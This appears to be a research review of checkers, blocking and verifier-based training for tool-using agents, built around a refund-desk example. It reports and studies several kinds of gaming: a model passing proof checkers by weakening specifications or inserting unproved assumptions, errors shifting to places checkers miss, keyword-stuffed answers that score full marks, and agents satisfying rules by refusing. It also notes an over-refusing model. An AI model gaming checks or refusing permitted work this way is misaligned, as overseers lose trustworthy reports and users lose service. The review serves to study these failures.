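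The agents completed 92 episodes correctly with or without the check, but with it the system accepted only 76 of them. Rejecting an episode did not undo any refunds or cancellations the agent had made. The agents with the checker succeeded slightly more often than a separate group without it (40.2% compared with 37.9%), but the checker can't have caused this because it acted only after each episode was over.

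Zhang and colleagues count a correct episode as a success even if the checker withholds it, so their estimates of the checker's economic value leave out the cost of rejecting correct work. In retail, the checker stopped 83 invalid episodes and withheld 16 correct ones. By a rough calculation, it is worth using if accepting an invalid episode costs more than about a fifth as much as withholding a correct one. The check added less than one cent to the cost of each episode. A shop would probably accept this trade for large refunds, but perhaps not for questions about opening hours.

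The benefit also varied between models. Compared with matched episodes without a checker, the false-pass rate fell by 6 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and by 100 points for Claude Haiku, although the Claude figure comes from only ten pairs of episodes.

Another version of the harness evaluated the agent's work and let the agent repair it. This version performed about the same as the plain agent, with a success rate of 36.2% against 37.9% and a false-pass rate of 57.0% against 58.3%, at twice the average cost. Retrying helped little here, perhaps because the agent had already changed the records or because the evaluation gave poor guidance.

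### Blocking a call and letting the agent continue

Blocking an invalid call prevents harm that a check at the end could only detect after the fact. Elkoussy and Perez tested two kinds of blocking on their workflow benchmark, with the same seven models and 360 runs per model and setting. In the milder setting, block-and-warn, the system stops an invalid call and sends the agent a warning. If the agent's next call is identical, the system treats it as a deliberate override and runs it. The stricter setting, soft-block, allows no override and ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

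| Model | No blocking | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn raised the average compliance score for five models and lowered it for the two Qwen models, which had the highest scores without blocking. It also raised the share of correct answers by 1.9 percentage points on average. The agents rarely used the override, so most of them evidently responded to the warning by doing something else.

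Elkoussy and Perez write that soft-block was the worst setting for four of the seven models, but their published scores show this for only three: Qwen3-Next-80B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6. Soft-block was the best setting for Qwen3.5-397B.

Stricter blocking can lower compliance because a run that ends early is missing the calls that should have followed. If the system stops the refund agent after the refund but before it closes the ticket, the trace breaks the ticket rule, and the shop has an open ticket for a settled case. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping in the middle of a procedure can leave real systems in an inconsistent state, and that some violations may require undoing earlier steps or asking a person for help.

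The blocks may also have been too strict. About 124,000 interventions concerned two types of rule, those on arguments taken from the prompt and those on the full sequence of tools. For scoring, both types only require the right calls to appear somewhere in the trace, in the right order where order matters. A later call could always still satisfy them, so neither type should ever stop a call under Elkoussy and Perez's criterion for blocking. The blocking program presumably applied stricter versions, which would also have stopped some calls that belong in valid traces. This could be why the two most compliant models did worse with warnings than without them.

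Even a system that never blocks a valid call can end up with an invalid trace. In Zhang's experiments, a mask excluded every token that would immediately break a rule, but when outputs were limited to 68 tokens, 74 of the 1,132 graphs reached the limit unfinished. The guaranteed method avoids this by always keeping a checked ending in reserve. It follows the model's preferred token only if it can find another valid ending within the limit. Otherwise, it takes the next step of the reserved ending. All 1,132 graphs were complete with this method. A refund agent could do something similar by reserving one call for every open ticket.

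A system may also be able to intervene before a predicted breach happens. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, combine a temporal-logic monitor with a predictor that estimates the risk of a future violation. When the risk is high, the system changes the agent's input or replaces its output. They report that this significantly reduced violations and largely preserved task performance. For the ticket rule, such a system could prompt an agent that seems about to say goodbye while a ticket is still open.

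### Agent-C and its guarantee

In Agent-C, Kamath and colleagues combine blocking with retries of single calls:

1. The model proposes a tool call.
2. The system looks up any records that the rules refer to and adds the call to the trace so far.
3. A solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be true, tests whether any continuation of this trace could satisfy all the rules.
4. If one exists, the tool runs. Otherwise the system discards the call and the model generates another.
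5. If the model uses up its attempts, it receives an error message with possible reasons and continues the conversation from there.

The system runs a call only if the solver confirms that a valid continuation exists, so it blocks the call if the solver runs out of time. With open-weight models, the system can regenerate the call from the start of the tool's name. Commercial services don't give it enough access to do this, so it has to send the whole prompt again. On retail tasks with Qwen3-8B, both methods produced 100% conformance, but regenerating from the tool's name gave a task success rate of 42.1%, compared with 36.5% for sending the prompt again. It also discarded an average of 18 tokens each time the system used the model, compared with 257.

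Every model that Kamath and colleagues tested with Agent-C reached 100% conformance, including in 34 adversarial scenarios in which a customer pursues something that the policy forbids. The table shows the ordinary tasks:

| Model and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Task success without Agent-C | Task success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 23.5% | 11.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
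| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Without enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 conformed 77.4% of the time overall, including in the adversarial scenarios. In the adversarial scenarios set at the retail desk, it conformed only 23.5% of the time.

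Part of the gain in task success comes from how Kamath and colleagues define it, since they count a task as successful only if the agent completed it without a breach. An agent that reads the right order before checking identity scores zero, even if it does everything else correctly. If Agent-C makes it check identity first, it scores one, although the customer gets the same result. The figures therefore don't show whether the agents reached the right outcome more often.

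The Agent-C results suggest that agents often recover from a block. Without Agent-C, Qwen3-32B followed the policy in only 37.7% of retail conversations. With Agent-C, it succeeded in 53.3%. Even if all the conversations that followed the policy without Agent-C had succeeded with it, at least 15 percentage points of that success rate must come from conversations in which the agent would otherwise have broken a rule.

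This depends on a checker that rarely rejects valid calls. Kamath and colleagues also tested DynaGuard, a language model that reads the written policy and judges each call. With Qwen3-32B on retail tasks, it raised conformance from 37.7% to 77.1% but lowered task success from 25.5% to 9.6%. In one conversation, it rejected many calls but still let the agent read out order details without having checked the customer's identity.

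The 100% figure has a mathematical proof behind it. Kamath and colleagues prove that any run that ends normally satisfies the formal rules, under several conditions:

- The formal rules must express the policy correctly. The proof covers only what the rules say, so a breach that the developer forgot to encode can still get through.
- The functions that look up the shop's records, which the developers of the tools write, must return the right answers.
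- No other process may change the records while the agent is working. If a colleague changes the payment method on an order between the check and the refund, the refund may break the policy even though the check was correct.
- Runs that end in an error are not covered. If the agent stops while a ticket is open, Agent-C can end the run with an error, but it can't make the agent close the ticket.

### Offering only permitted moves

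Agent-C lets the model propose an invalid call and then discards it. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a software library that removes invalid tools from the list before the model chooses. The developer describes the protocol as a set of states and specifies which tools the agent can use in each. In Sikaroudi's example of a refund agent, the first state offers only the identity check. A successful check leads to a state that offers only a refund proposal, which a person then approves or rejects. If the model names a tool that isn't on its current list, the program returns an error instead of running the tool.

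This works with commercial models because it doesn't need access to token probabilities. It should also avoid the distortion that token masks can cause, since the model knows which tools exist before it starts to write a tool's name. The library rejects any protocol with a state from which the agent cannot reach an end state, so the agent always has a permitted way to finish, but it isn't forced to finish.

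Changing the list of available tools can confuse the model. In an early trial, a model treated a result as unreliable because the tool that produced it was no longer listed. Sikaroudi then added an explanation to the prompt and made every tool result end with the actions available at that point.

The experiment uses 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before the agent changes any booking. Concordat always offers the agent lookup tools, but it offers tools that change records only when the customer's latest message contains "yes", "yep" or "yeah". Sikaroudi instructed the simulated customers to resist the first request for confirmation, with phrases such as "just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if the agent asked again.

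| Model | Tools offered | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | All | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Permitted only | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| GPT-4.1 | All | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Permitted only | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

The zeros follow from the design, because the same search for "yes" both controls the tools and defines an unconfirmed change. That search would accept "yes, but not that one" as consent. The standard agent's violations and the effect on task success are more informative. Sikaroudi read the customer messages before 49 of the unconfirmed changes and found only two cases where the customer had arguably agreed, by saying "go ahead".

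Neither difference in tasks passed is statistically significant, though with so few runs a moderate loss could go unnoticed. Haiku passed 13 runs with the full set of tools that it failed with the restricted set. In 11 of those, the restricted agent had handed the customer to a human after repeated refusals. Before the GPT-4.1 runs, Sikaroudi told the restricted agent to restate the change and ask again instead of handing the customer over. With GPT-4.1, the restricted agent transferred 7 customers and the standard agent transferred 11. Since the model and the instructions changed together, the effect of the new instructions can't be separated from the effect of the new model.

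When customers were cooperative, Haiku made no unconfirmed changes in any of the 50 tasks, even with all tools available. A developer who tested only with cooperative customers would have concluded that the agent didn't need a block. The benchmark's score wouldn't have revealed the problem either. In the first set of Haiku runs under pressure, the standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks, and 8 of them still received full marks because the bookings ended up as the customer wanted.

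## How much of the protocol the checker covers

Whether a developer uses a checker in training or as a filter, it can act only on the breaches it detects. If a developer claims that a checker covers 80% of a protocol, the figure could refer to any of three quantities:

- rule coverage, the share of the protocol's rules that the checker encodes
- coverage, the share of invalid outputs that the checker flags
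- the checked share, the share of training outputs that the checker examines at all

### Four rules out of five

A program can encode four of the refund agent's five rules, so the program's rule coverage is 80%. It leaves out the promise rule, which requires a judgement about meaning. In the invented example below, 200 of 1,000 conversations are invalid, and each of these breaks one rule.

| Rule | Encoded | Invalid conversations | Flagged |
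|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Identity | Yes | 20 | 20 |
| Amount | Yes | 10 | 9 |
| Ticket | Yes | 20 | 20 |
| Promise | No | 140 | 0 |
| Total | 4 of 5 | 200 | 59 |

The checker flags 59 of the 200 invalid conversations, so its coverage is about 30%. If another agent broke the identity rule 140 times and the promise rule 20 times, the same checker would flag 179 of 200, or about 90%.

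Training can change coverage, because coverage depends on the agent as well as the checker. If training eliminated the 59 flagged breaches but none of the other 141, coverage would drop to zero even though the checker stayed the same. A developer who measured coverage before training has to measure it again afterwards.

The share of outputs checked matters when checks are slow. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge training outputs, and each batch of 512 took about 180 seconds, roughly 80% of the time for a training step. A developer might save time by checking only half of the outputs. If the unchecked half still goes into the training set, a checker with 70% coverage removes only 35% of the invalid outputs. Discarding the unchecked half avoids this problem but leaves less data to train on.

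### The limit that coverage sets

Let p be the share of outputs that are invalid and c the checker's coverage, and suppose that the checker never rejects a valid output. It removes a share pc of all outputs, so 1 − pc remain. Of all outputs, p(1 − c) are invalid and get through. The delivered invalid rate is therefore:

delivered invalid rate = p(1 − c) ÷ (1 − pc)

With p = 20% and c = 70%, this is 0.06 ÷ 0.86, or 7.0%. The table keeps p at 20% and varies the coverage. All the numbers in this and the following calculations are illustrative, not measured.

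| Coverage | Delivered invalid rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 30% | 14.9% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 70% | 7.0% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.25% |

This agent would need a checker with 96% coverage to deliver at most 1% invalid outputs. An agent that starts with 5% invalid outputs would need only 81% coverage.

False rejections raise the share of delivered outputs that are invalid, because they remove valid outputs but not the breaches the checker missed. If the checker also rejected 10% of valid outputs, the invalid share in the example would rise from 7.0% to 7.7%.

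If every prompt has the same invalid rate, ideal fine-tuning on the passing outputs also reaches 7.0%, because it reproduces what a filter with unlimited retries delivers. Suppose instead that half of the prompts never produce an invalid output and the other half produce one 40% of the time. The average is still 20%, and a filter that simply withholds failed outputs still delivers 7.0%, but partly because it answers fewer of the difficult prompts. A trained agent answers all of them, so its invalid rate would be 16.7% on the difficult prompts and 8.3% overall, the same as for a filter that retries until an output passes.

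### When training changes the missed breaches

Real training need not preserve the proportions among the outputs that pass. In the example, 14% of outputs are flagged breaches and 6% are unflagged ones. When training eliminates the flagged breaches, their 14 percentage points of probability have to go somewhere. If a share m of them goes to unflagged breaches and the rest to valid outputs, the trained agent's unaided invalid rate is:

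unaided invalid rate = p(1 − c) + m × pc

| Effect of training | Unaided invalid rate |
|---|---|
| The 14 points spread in proportion, as with a filter (m = 7%) | 7.0% |
| A quarter of them go to unflagged breaches | 9.5% |
| Half of them go to unflagged breaches | 13% |
| All of them go to unflagged breaches | 20% |
| All of them go to valid outputs, and half of the unflagged breaches also disappear | 3% |

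If training stops the refund agent from issuing unauthorised refunds, it might placate customers by promising refunds later, which the checker can't detect. Or it might learn to consult the policy before it acts, and so make fewer improper promises too. The checker would report no breaches in any row of the table, so the developer couldn't tell from its reports which of these had happened. For the same reason, using the checker to filter the trained agent's outputs would remove nothing.

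### How much of a real policy a program can check

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, went through three agent policies and asked of each requirement whether ordinary program code could enforce it:

| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench (voice assistant in a car) | 18 | 17 (94%) |
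| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Simple measures, such as validating a call's arguments or showing the user a fixed confirmation request, were enough for 88 of the 93. The other five needed rules about the order of calls or the flow of information.

Code could not enforce some requirements, such as rules about tone, bans on unsupported statements, and rules about the order of an agent's questions. Others depended on common sense, such as a rule that forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest that a developer could replace this with a cruder rule that blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This would raise rule coverage, but it would also turn away a customer who writes "I want to be paid for the delay", and the agent could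 still promise compensation in its text.

The 74% probably overstates what a typical company could encode. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security, and only five stated verifiable rules for the agent as a whole. Two of the three policies come from those five. Language models wrote the third, a medical policy, partly in response to a request for verifiable rules. Hong and colleagues call their figure a lower bound, however, because other techniques might enforce more of the requirements.

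Rules that a program could enforce also don't always get written. Of the 34 enforceable medical requirements, the benchmark already enforced one, and Hong and colleagues implemented 23. The other ten needed medical knowledge they didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each drug. Coverage was therefore 24 of 57 requirements, or 42%. They report no violations once their rules were active, but they counted only violations of rules they had encoded.

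Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, tested a broader set of rules on the same medical policy. They had language models translate the policy into code, added constraints from Hong and colleagues' software, and replayed recorded runs against the resulting rules. Of the 300 ordinary runs recorded with the 23 hand-written rules active, the new rules blocked 167, or 55.7%.

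Mondl and colleagues interpret the blocked runs as violations of the rest of the policy. But the study measured how often the rules blocked a run, not whether each block was correct, so some could equally be false rejections. The rules stopped 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record, so an agent under these rules could hardly do its job. A high block rate is therefore weak evidence that the rules cover much of the policy.

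Instructions from working software projects are a less selective source of evidence. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected the instruction files for coding agents from 64 popular public projects. The files contained 1,361 instructions that require, forbid or set conditions on an action. Language models labelled the statements, and people reviewed a sample of 100.

| What a checker would have to examine | Share of instructions |
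|---|---|
| Meaning only, such as reasoning or style | 17% |
| The contents of files | 38% |
| A single action | 29% |
| The order of actions or the flow of data | 16% |

A program could in principle observe enough to check 83% of the instructions. But only 26.4% of those, or about 22% of all instructions, spell out everything needed to write the rule. For example, to enforce "run the full test suite before committing", whoever writes the rule has to know which command runs the tests. Such context is necessary for 95% of the instructions about order or data flow. Rules could therefore cover anywhere from 22% to 83% of these projects' instructions, depending on how much the person or agent writing them knows about the project. A refund desk would probably have more instructions about meaning, because its agent talks to customers.

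### Encoded rules that don't work

A rule can count towards rule coverage even if it flags nothing or blocks everything. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn written policies into rules for tool calls. Automatic tests found defects in 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop. One candidate, meant to require authentication before any other action, blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two that authenticate customers.

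A developer would notice that error in the first conversation, but the opposite error is harder to spot. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a wrong assumption about a tool's fields can produce a rule that never matches anything and raises no error. If the refund tool is called "refund_order" and the identity rule is written for "issue_refund", the checker will report perfect compliance. Vague wording causes similar problems, which *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) says include incomplete and incorrect rules.

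One safeguard is to translate the policy twice and compare the results. Anand and colleagues separately generated a model of the procedure and a set of checks from manuals of more than 50 pages, then used a solver to test whether the two agreed. This can expose a mistake in one translation, but not a misreading that both share.

### Training on the checkable rules alone

Peng and colleagues measured what happens when the reward leaves out the rules that code can't check. They trained a language model to follow instructions with several constraints each, such as a maximum length or a particular style. Their data contains about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints. Programs checked length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judged the other constraints, which made up about 77.7% of the total. The share that code can't check may be somewhat lower, because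 the programs checked only those three types.

The researchers trained the same starting model with GRPO under different rewards and tested it on three benchmarks. IFEval uses constraints that a program can check, Multi-IF has several rounds of instructions in several languages, and CFBench covers a wider range of constraints.

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third round | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
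| No further training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Programs only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Judge only, for the constraints without programs | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Judge only, for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Programs and judge | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |

Training with the programs alone did much worse than training with the combined reward. It scored 9.8 points lower even on IFEval, where programs can check every constraint, so training on constraints that programs can't check seems to have helped there too. On CFBench, it scored four points below the untrained model and 13 points below the combined reward. Peng and colleagues report one score per reward, with no spread over repeated runs, so the four-point drop may be due to chance, but the 13-point gap is less likely to be.

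Adding a judge lets the checker cover every rule, but it doesn't make the checker reliable. In a preliminary test, the combined checker had to pick the better of two responses. When the worse response broke only style or content constraints, it picked correctly in 48.1% of cases, compared with 13.2% for programs alone.

### A reply that passed the checker

One reply from the investment assistant in ToolRLA shows a breach that is hard to encode. An adviser asked whether a client's account showed any large recent redemptions. The assistant, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, correctly reported that the client had withdrawn $500,000. It then speculated that she might be losing confidence in the market and recommended monitoring her emotional state.

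The automatic checker first searches for banned patterns, such as a guaranteed return or a recommendation of a particular stock, and then applies a small classifier to subtler cases. The reply contained neither and passed, but it still violated the protocol because nothing in the account supported its claim about the client's feelings. A filter using the same checker would also have let the reply through.

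Liu added a preference-training stage for such cases. The model wrote four to six answers to each of 2,500 sensitive questions from advisers. Two compliance officers compared the answers, a third settled disagreements, and Liu used the resulting pairs to train the model with DPO. The trained model first refused 8% of requests that it should have answered. Liu reduced this to 1.5% by adding about 300 pairs in which a helpful answer was preferred to an overcautious one and by keeping the model closer to its starting point. When asked about the same client, the final model reported only the redemption.

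Liu reports that violations fell from 12% to 0.8%, but the preference stage probably accounts for only part of this drop. Liu gives 12% as both the old system's rate and the rate just before the preference stage. Reinforcement learning had probably already prevented some violations, since they rose when Liu removed the compliance penalty from its reward. The 0.8% is most informative if compliance officers counted the violations rather than the automatic checker, which had let through the kind of reply that the preference stage was meant to prevent.

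In this case, people judged the parts of the protocol that the checker didn't cover. Their judgements changed the model but not the checker, so the checker would still pass the same reply if the model wrote it again.

### Measuring coverage

A developer can estimate coverage by planting errors in valid outputs and counting how many the checker flags. For the refund agent, the developer could delete the identity check from some traces, change the refund in others, and add an improper promise to the rest.

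Thimmaraju, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *EnterpriseSynth*, did this with a checker for tool calls. Their system creates training examples from a service's machine-readable description without ever calling the service. The checker compares each example with that description. To test it, they corrupted valid examples in four ways:

| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Wrong request method | 12 of 12 |
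| Missing required argument | 11 of 11 |
| Address that doesn't exist | 12 of 12 |
| Argument of the wrong type | 8 of 9 |

In the final results, the checker detected 98% of the errors, up from 57–80% in the first round. The first-round rate was lower partly because the program reading the descriptions skipped any argument defined in a shared section of the file. After the researchers corrected this, the program found 1,721 required arguments for GitHub's service instead of 67. They also fixed the type checks and the program that planted the errors.

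The 98% detection rate is based on 43 of 44 planted errors, so the true rate for errors of these kinds could be as low as 88%. The test also covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. When Thimmaraju and colleagues evaluated the models trained on these examples, 48.9% of the calls were correct by a simple measure that checked only whether they went to the right part of the service. Only 21.3% were correct when a language-model judge also assessed the choice and values of the arguments. A call with a well-formed but wrong account number would pass all four checks above.

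Detection rates for planted errors estimate coverage only if the developer weights each rate by how often the agent makes that type of error. In the refund example, a checker that catches all planted errors of four types and none of the fifth has an average detection rate of 80%, but its coverage is about 30% because the fifth type makes up about 70% of the agent's errors.

A more direct method is to have people review a random sample of the outputs that passed. Suppose the checker correctly flags 140 of 1,000 outputs, and reviewers find 21 invalid outputs among 300 that passed. That 7% rate suggests that about 60 of the 860 passing outputs are invalid. The checker therefore catches about 140 of 200 invalid outputs, which is 70% coverage. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 78%. Even if reviewers found no invalid outputs among the 300, as many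 as 1% of the passing outputs could still be invalid.

### When the checker gives no verdict

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a checker that abstains when the available evidence isn't enough to judge an output. After each episode, the checker decides whether an agent that operates ordinary software through the screen completed its task. If the task was to save a note, for example, the checker can open the stored file and see whether the text is there. It doesn't accept the agent's own report of success as proof.

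The checker marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. If a mandatory requirement remains unknown and none is unmet, it abstains, so that the episode doesn't receive a training label that the evidence fails to support. For the overall scores, Sun and colleagues count an abstention as a rejection:

| Test environment | Episodes decided | Accuracy when decided | Failed episodes rejected | Successful episodes rejected | Failures among accepted episodes |
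|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 82% | 95.1% | 92.3% | 12.1% | 9.4% |
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 78% | 88.7% | 86.1% | 28.7% | 19.7% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 70% | 91.6% | 94.6% | 40.0% | 22.6% |

If a failed task counts as an invalid output, the column of rejected failures gives the coverage. Coverage was highest on ScienceBoard, but so was the share of failures among accepted episodes. About three quarters of all ScienceBoard episodes were failures, and the checker also rejected 40% of the successful ones. A high starting invalid rate and false rejections can therefore outweigh a small advantage in coverage.

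The developer has to decide how training should treat an abstention. Treating it as a failure would penalise the agent for successful work that the checker couldn't confirm. Leaving the episode out avoids this but lowers the checked share, and the omitted episodes probably won't be random. If the refund checker abstains whenever a customer switches accounts mid-conversation, the agent gets no training on those conversations.

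### Proof checkers

A proof checker verifies that a program meets a formal specification for every possible input, while tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. The checker therefore catches every error that the specification rules out. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a checker as a reward.

One of their examples is a program that finds a number in a list. It must return the position of the first match, or the length of the list if there is none. The specification has three clauses:

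1. The result lies between 0 and the length of the list.
2. If the result is less than the length, the number is at that position.
3. The number doesn't appear anywhere before that position.

Without the third clause, a program that always returns the length of the list would pass, because it satisfies the first clause and the second never applies. The proof would be valid even though the program never finds anything, and Agent-C's guarantee has the same limit.

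A model in training could pass the proof checker without a valid proof by weakening the specification, excluding difficult inputs, or inserting a statement that makes the checker assume what the program was supposed to prove. Ma and colleagues therefore run an audit that overrides the proof checker. It compares the submitted specification with the original and searches for unproved assumptions. A complete, legitimate proof scores between 2 and 3, and a legitimate partial proof scores between 0 and 1. A proof of an altered specification scores at most 0, and one that relies on a forbidden assumption scores at most −2.

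After training with this reward, the share of test problems with a complete proof on SWE-Proof, a benchmark based on real software faults, rose from 56.3% to 100%. These proofs are about a simplified model of each project, not the project's own code. When the agent also had to repair the real code, 72.5% of its repairs passed the project's tests, up from 59.6% before training.

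## What training does to errors the checker misses

Training on a checker's verdicts directly discourages only the breaches that the checker flags. There are two opposed claims about what happens to the others:

- Carry-over: an agent that learns the checked rules also learns something more general, such as reading its instructions closely, so it breaks fewer unchecked rules too.
- Displacement: training favours whatever earns the reward most easily, so the agent's errors move to places where the checker can't see them.

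Carry-over and displacement predict different changes in the unflagged invalid rate, which is the share of all outputs that are invalid but not flagged. Suppose that before training, 14% of the agent's outputs are flagged breaches and 6% are unflagged breaches. Carry-over predicts that the unflagged rate will fall below 6%, while displacement predicts that it will rise above 7%, the rate that would result from only filtering out the flagged outputs.

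A developer can tell these outcomes apart only by testing the trained agent on rules that weren't part of the reward. Elkoussy and Perez's held-out workflow patterns don't provide such a test, because the same kinds of rules determined both the reward and the test score.

### Testing on instructions that training left out

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on written answers. They started with IFEval, a benchmark with 25 templates for instructions that a short program can check, such as a limit on the number of sentences. By mid-2025, many models scored above 80% on it, including some with only two billion parameters. The team wrote 58 new templates for a second benchmark, IFBench, and leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. The team concludes that most models had overfitted to the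 older, narrower set. But part of the gap must come from difficulty, because the team deliberately chose challenging instructions, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions.

They then used GRPO to train an eight-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3, on the IFEval templates and 29 further ones, none of which appear in IFBench. Programs checked whether the model's responses followed each instruction, and the reward was based on the results. In a variant, the reward also depended on a second model's score for general answer quality.

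| Training | IFEval (templates seen in training) | IFBench (unseen templates) | AlpacaEval 2 (general answer quality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Programs only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Programs and quality model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

With programs alone, the score on unseen templates rose by 19 points, which is clear evidence of carry-over. Failures on these templates fell by 26% (from 74.5% to 55.4%), compared with 59% on the templates seen in training (from 18.9% to 7.8%), so the carry-over was weaker than the direct effect. Peng and colleagues also found improvements on most types of instruction that their training data didn't include.

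The unseen instructions required some skills that the model had already practised in training. Pyatkin and colleagues designed the 29 extra training templates to train copying, counting and formatting, which IFBench also tests. The gains varied widely between categories. Scores for instructions about words rose from 7.0 to 48.1, while those for counting rose only from 45.3 to 53.1.

Several experiments varied how wide the training set was:

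- Adding between 5 and 25 of the IFEval templates to the 29 new ones improved IFEval scores but made little difference on IFBench.
- Training on prompts with up to five or six instructions each worked better than training on up to three, although the test prompts contain at most three.
- When training asked for a maximum of 20 to 40 sentences and the test asked for 1 to 20, the model did worse than with matching ranges. A training range that included the test range and extended beyond it did as well or better.
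- Leaving out all the training templates about length or keywords hurt IFEval scores the most. Leaving out those about capital letters or format hardly mattered.

Varied practice therefore helps, but how much depends on what the variety adds. The refund agent would probably handle a new ordering rule better after practice with many amounts and several kinds of ordering rule than after more examples of the identity rule.

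A model can do well on the rules it was trained on without doing well on others. In a separate GRPO run on about 32,000 prompts, the same starting model reached 89.7 on IFEval, close to the 92.2 in the table, but only 30.6 on IFBench. A developer who looked only at scores on the checked rules would have thought the two trained models were similar.

### When checked and unchecked requirements compete

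The same training made the answers worse in a way the programs couldn't detect. The general quality score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. A GPT-4.1 judge rated how well each answer met the request, ignoring the checkable instructions, and gave the trained model lower ratings than the original.

In one example, a prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. It also required at least 972 words, five uses of the word "interview", four other keywords and six highlighted passages. The trained model filled its answer with repetitions of the required words in bold and showed no working on the shop's prices. Such an answer can still get full marks from programs that count words and highlights.

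The experiment supports both claims, because they concern different requirements. Copying a passage exactly and staying within a word limit draw on similar skills, so practice on one can help with the other. Solving the pricing problem competes with fitting in the keywords, so a reward that covers only the keywords pushes the model away from solving the problem. At the refund desk, learning to check identity before a refund might also teach the agent to check it before an address change. The rule against improper promises is at greater risk, because breaking it can placate customers without lowering the agent's reward.

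The variant with the quality model is meant to restore the balance. If a response earns anything from the programs, it gains another point when the quality model scores it above 7 and loses half a point otherwise. This brought general quality back to 31.6. The gain on unseen instructions shrank from 19 points to about 4.5, though Pyatkin and colleagues describe the resulting model as scoring slightly lower on instruction following. The variant also used half as many rollouts per prompt, so the added reward may not be the only cause of these changes.

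### Satisfying a rule by doing nothing

An agent can satisfy many rules by avoiding the situation in which they apply. For example, every refusal passes Elkoussy and Perez's grounding rule, which allows an answer to name only what the agent has read. Similarly, a refund agent can satisfy a rule against leaving tickets open by never opening one.

Elkoussy and Perez observed the effect when they told models to answer only from retrieved evidence and otherwise refuse. Under this strict prompt, the share of Gemma-4-31B's answers that passed the rule rose from 1.6% to 13.1%. Correct answers accounted for only 3.4 percentage points of the 11.5-point increase, and the rest were mostly refusals. For Qwen3.5-397B, the share rose from zero to 3.7%, and correct answers accounted for 0.3 points of that increase.

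This result shows that a reward based on the grounding rule alone would give a refusal full reward, but it isn't evidence that training causes refusals, because the models hadn't been trained on the rule. The *GrammarRL* experiments come closer to showing an effect of training, since their smallest model learned to leave name fields empty. Elkoussy and Perez's training reward didn't include the grounding rule, and its term for correct answers makes refusing less rewarding.

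### Two training runs with opposite effects

Training can also change behaviour that no rule mentions, such as how many steps an agent takes. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs from the OpenThoughts-Agent project in which this behaviour changed in opposite directions. Both started from the same eight-billion-parameter model and used the same reinforcement learning method, which compares rollouts for the same prompt, as GRPO does. One run trained on short Python problems with automatic unit tests, and the other, which Raoof and colleagues call the "LLM-verifier" run, trained on freelance tasks.

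| Change after training | Python problems | Freelance tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per trace | +32% | −11% |
| Tool calls per trace | +31% | −8% |
| Reasoning text per trace | +116% | −42% |
| Phrases of self-correction | +81% | −59% |
| Total text per conversation | +29% | +1% |

The comparison can't show that the difference is displacement, with a lenient judge rewarding an agent for cutting corners. Raoof and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, the only thing they deliberately changed. Python problems and freelance tasks require different amounts of exploration, whoever scores them. It is also unclear whether a model judged the attempts. They describe the freelance set as "LLM-verified", which could mean that a model vetted the tasks beforehand, and they describe the reward in every run only as pass or fail.

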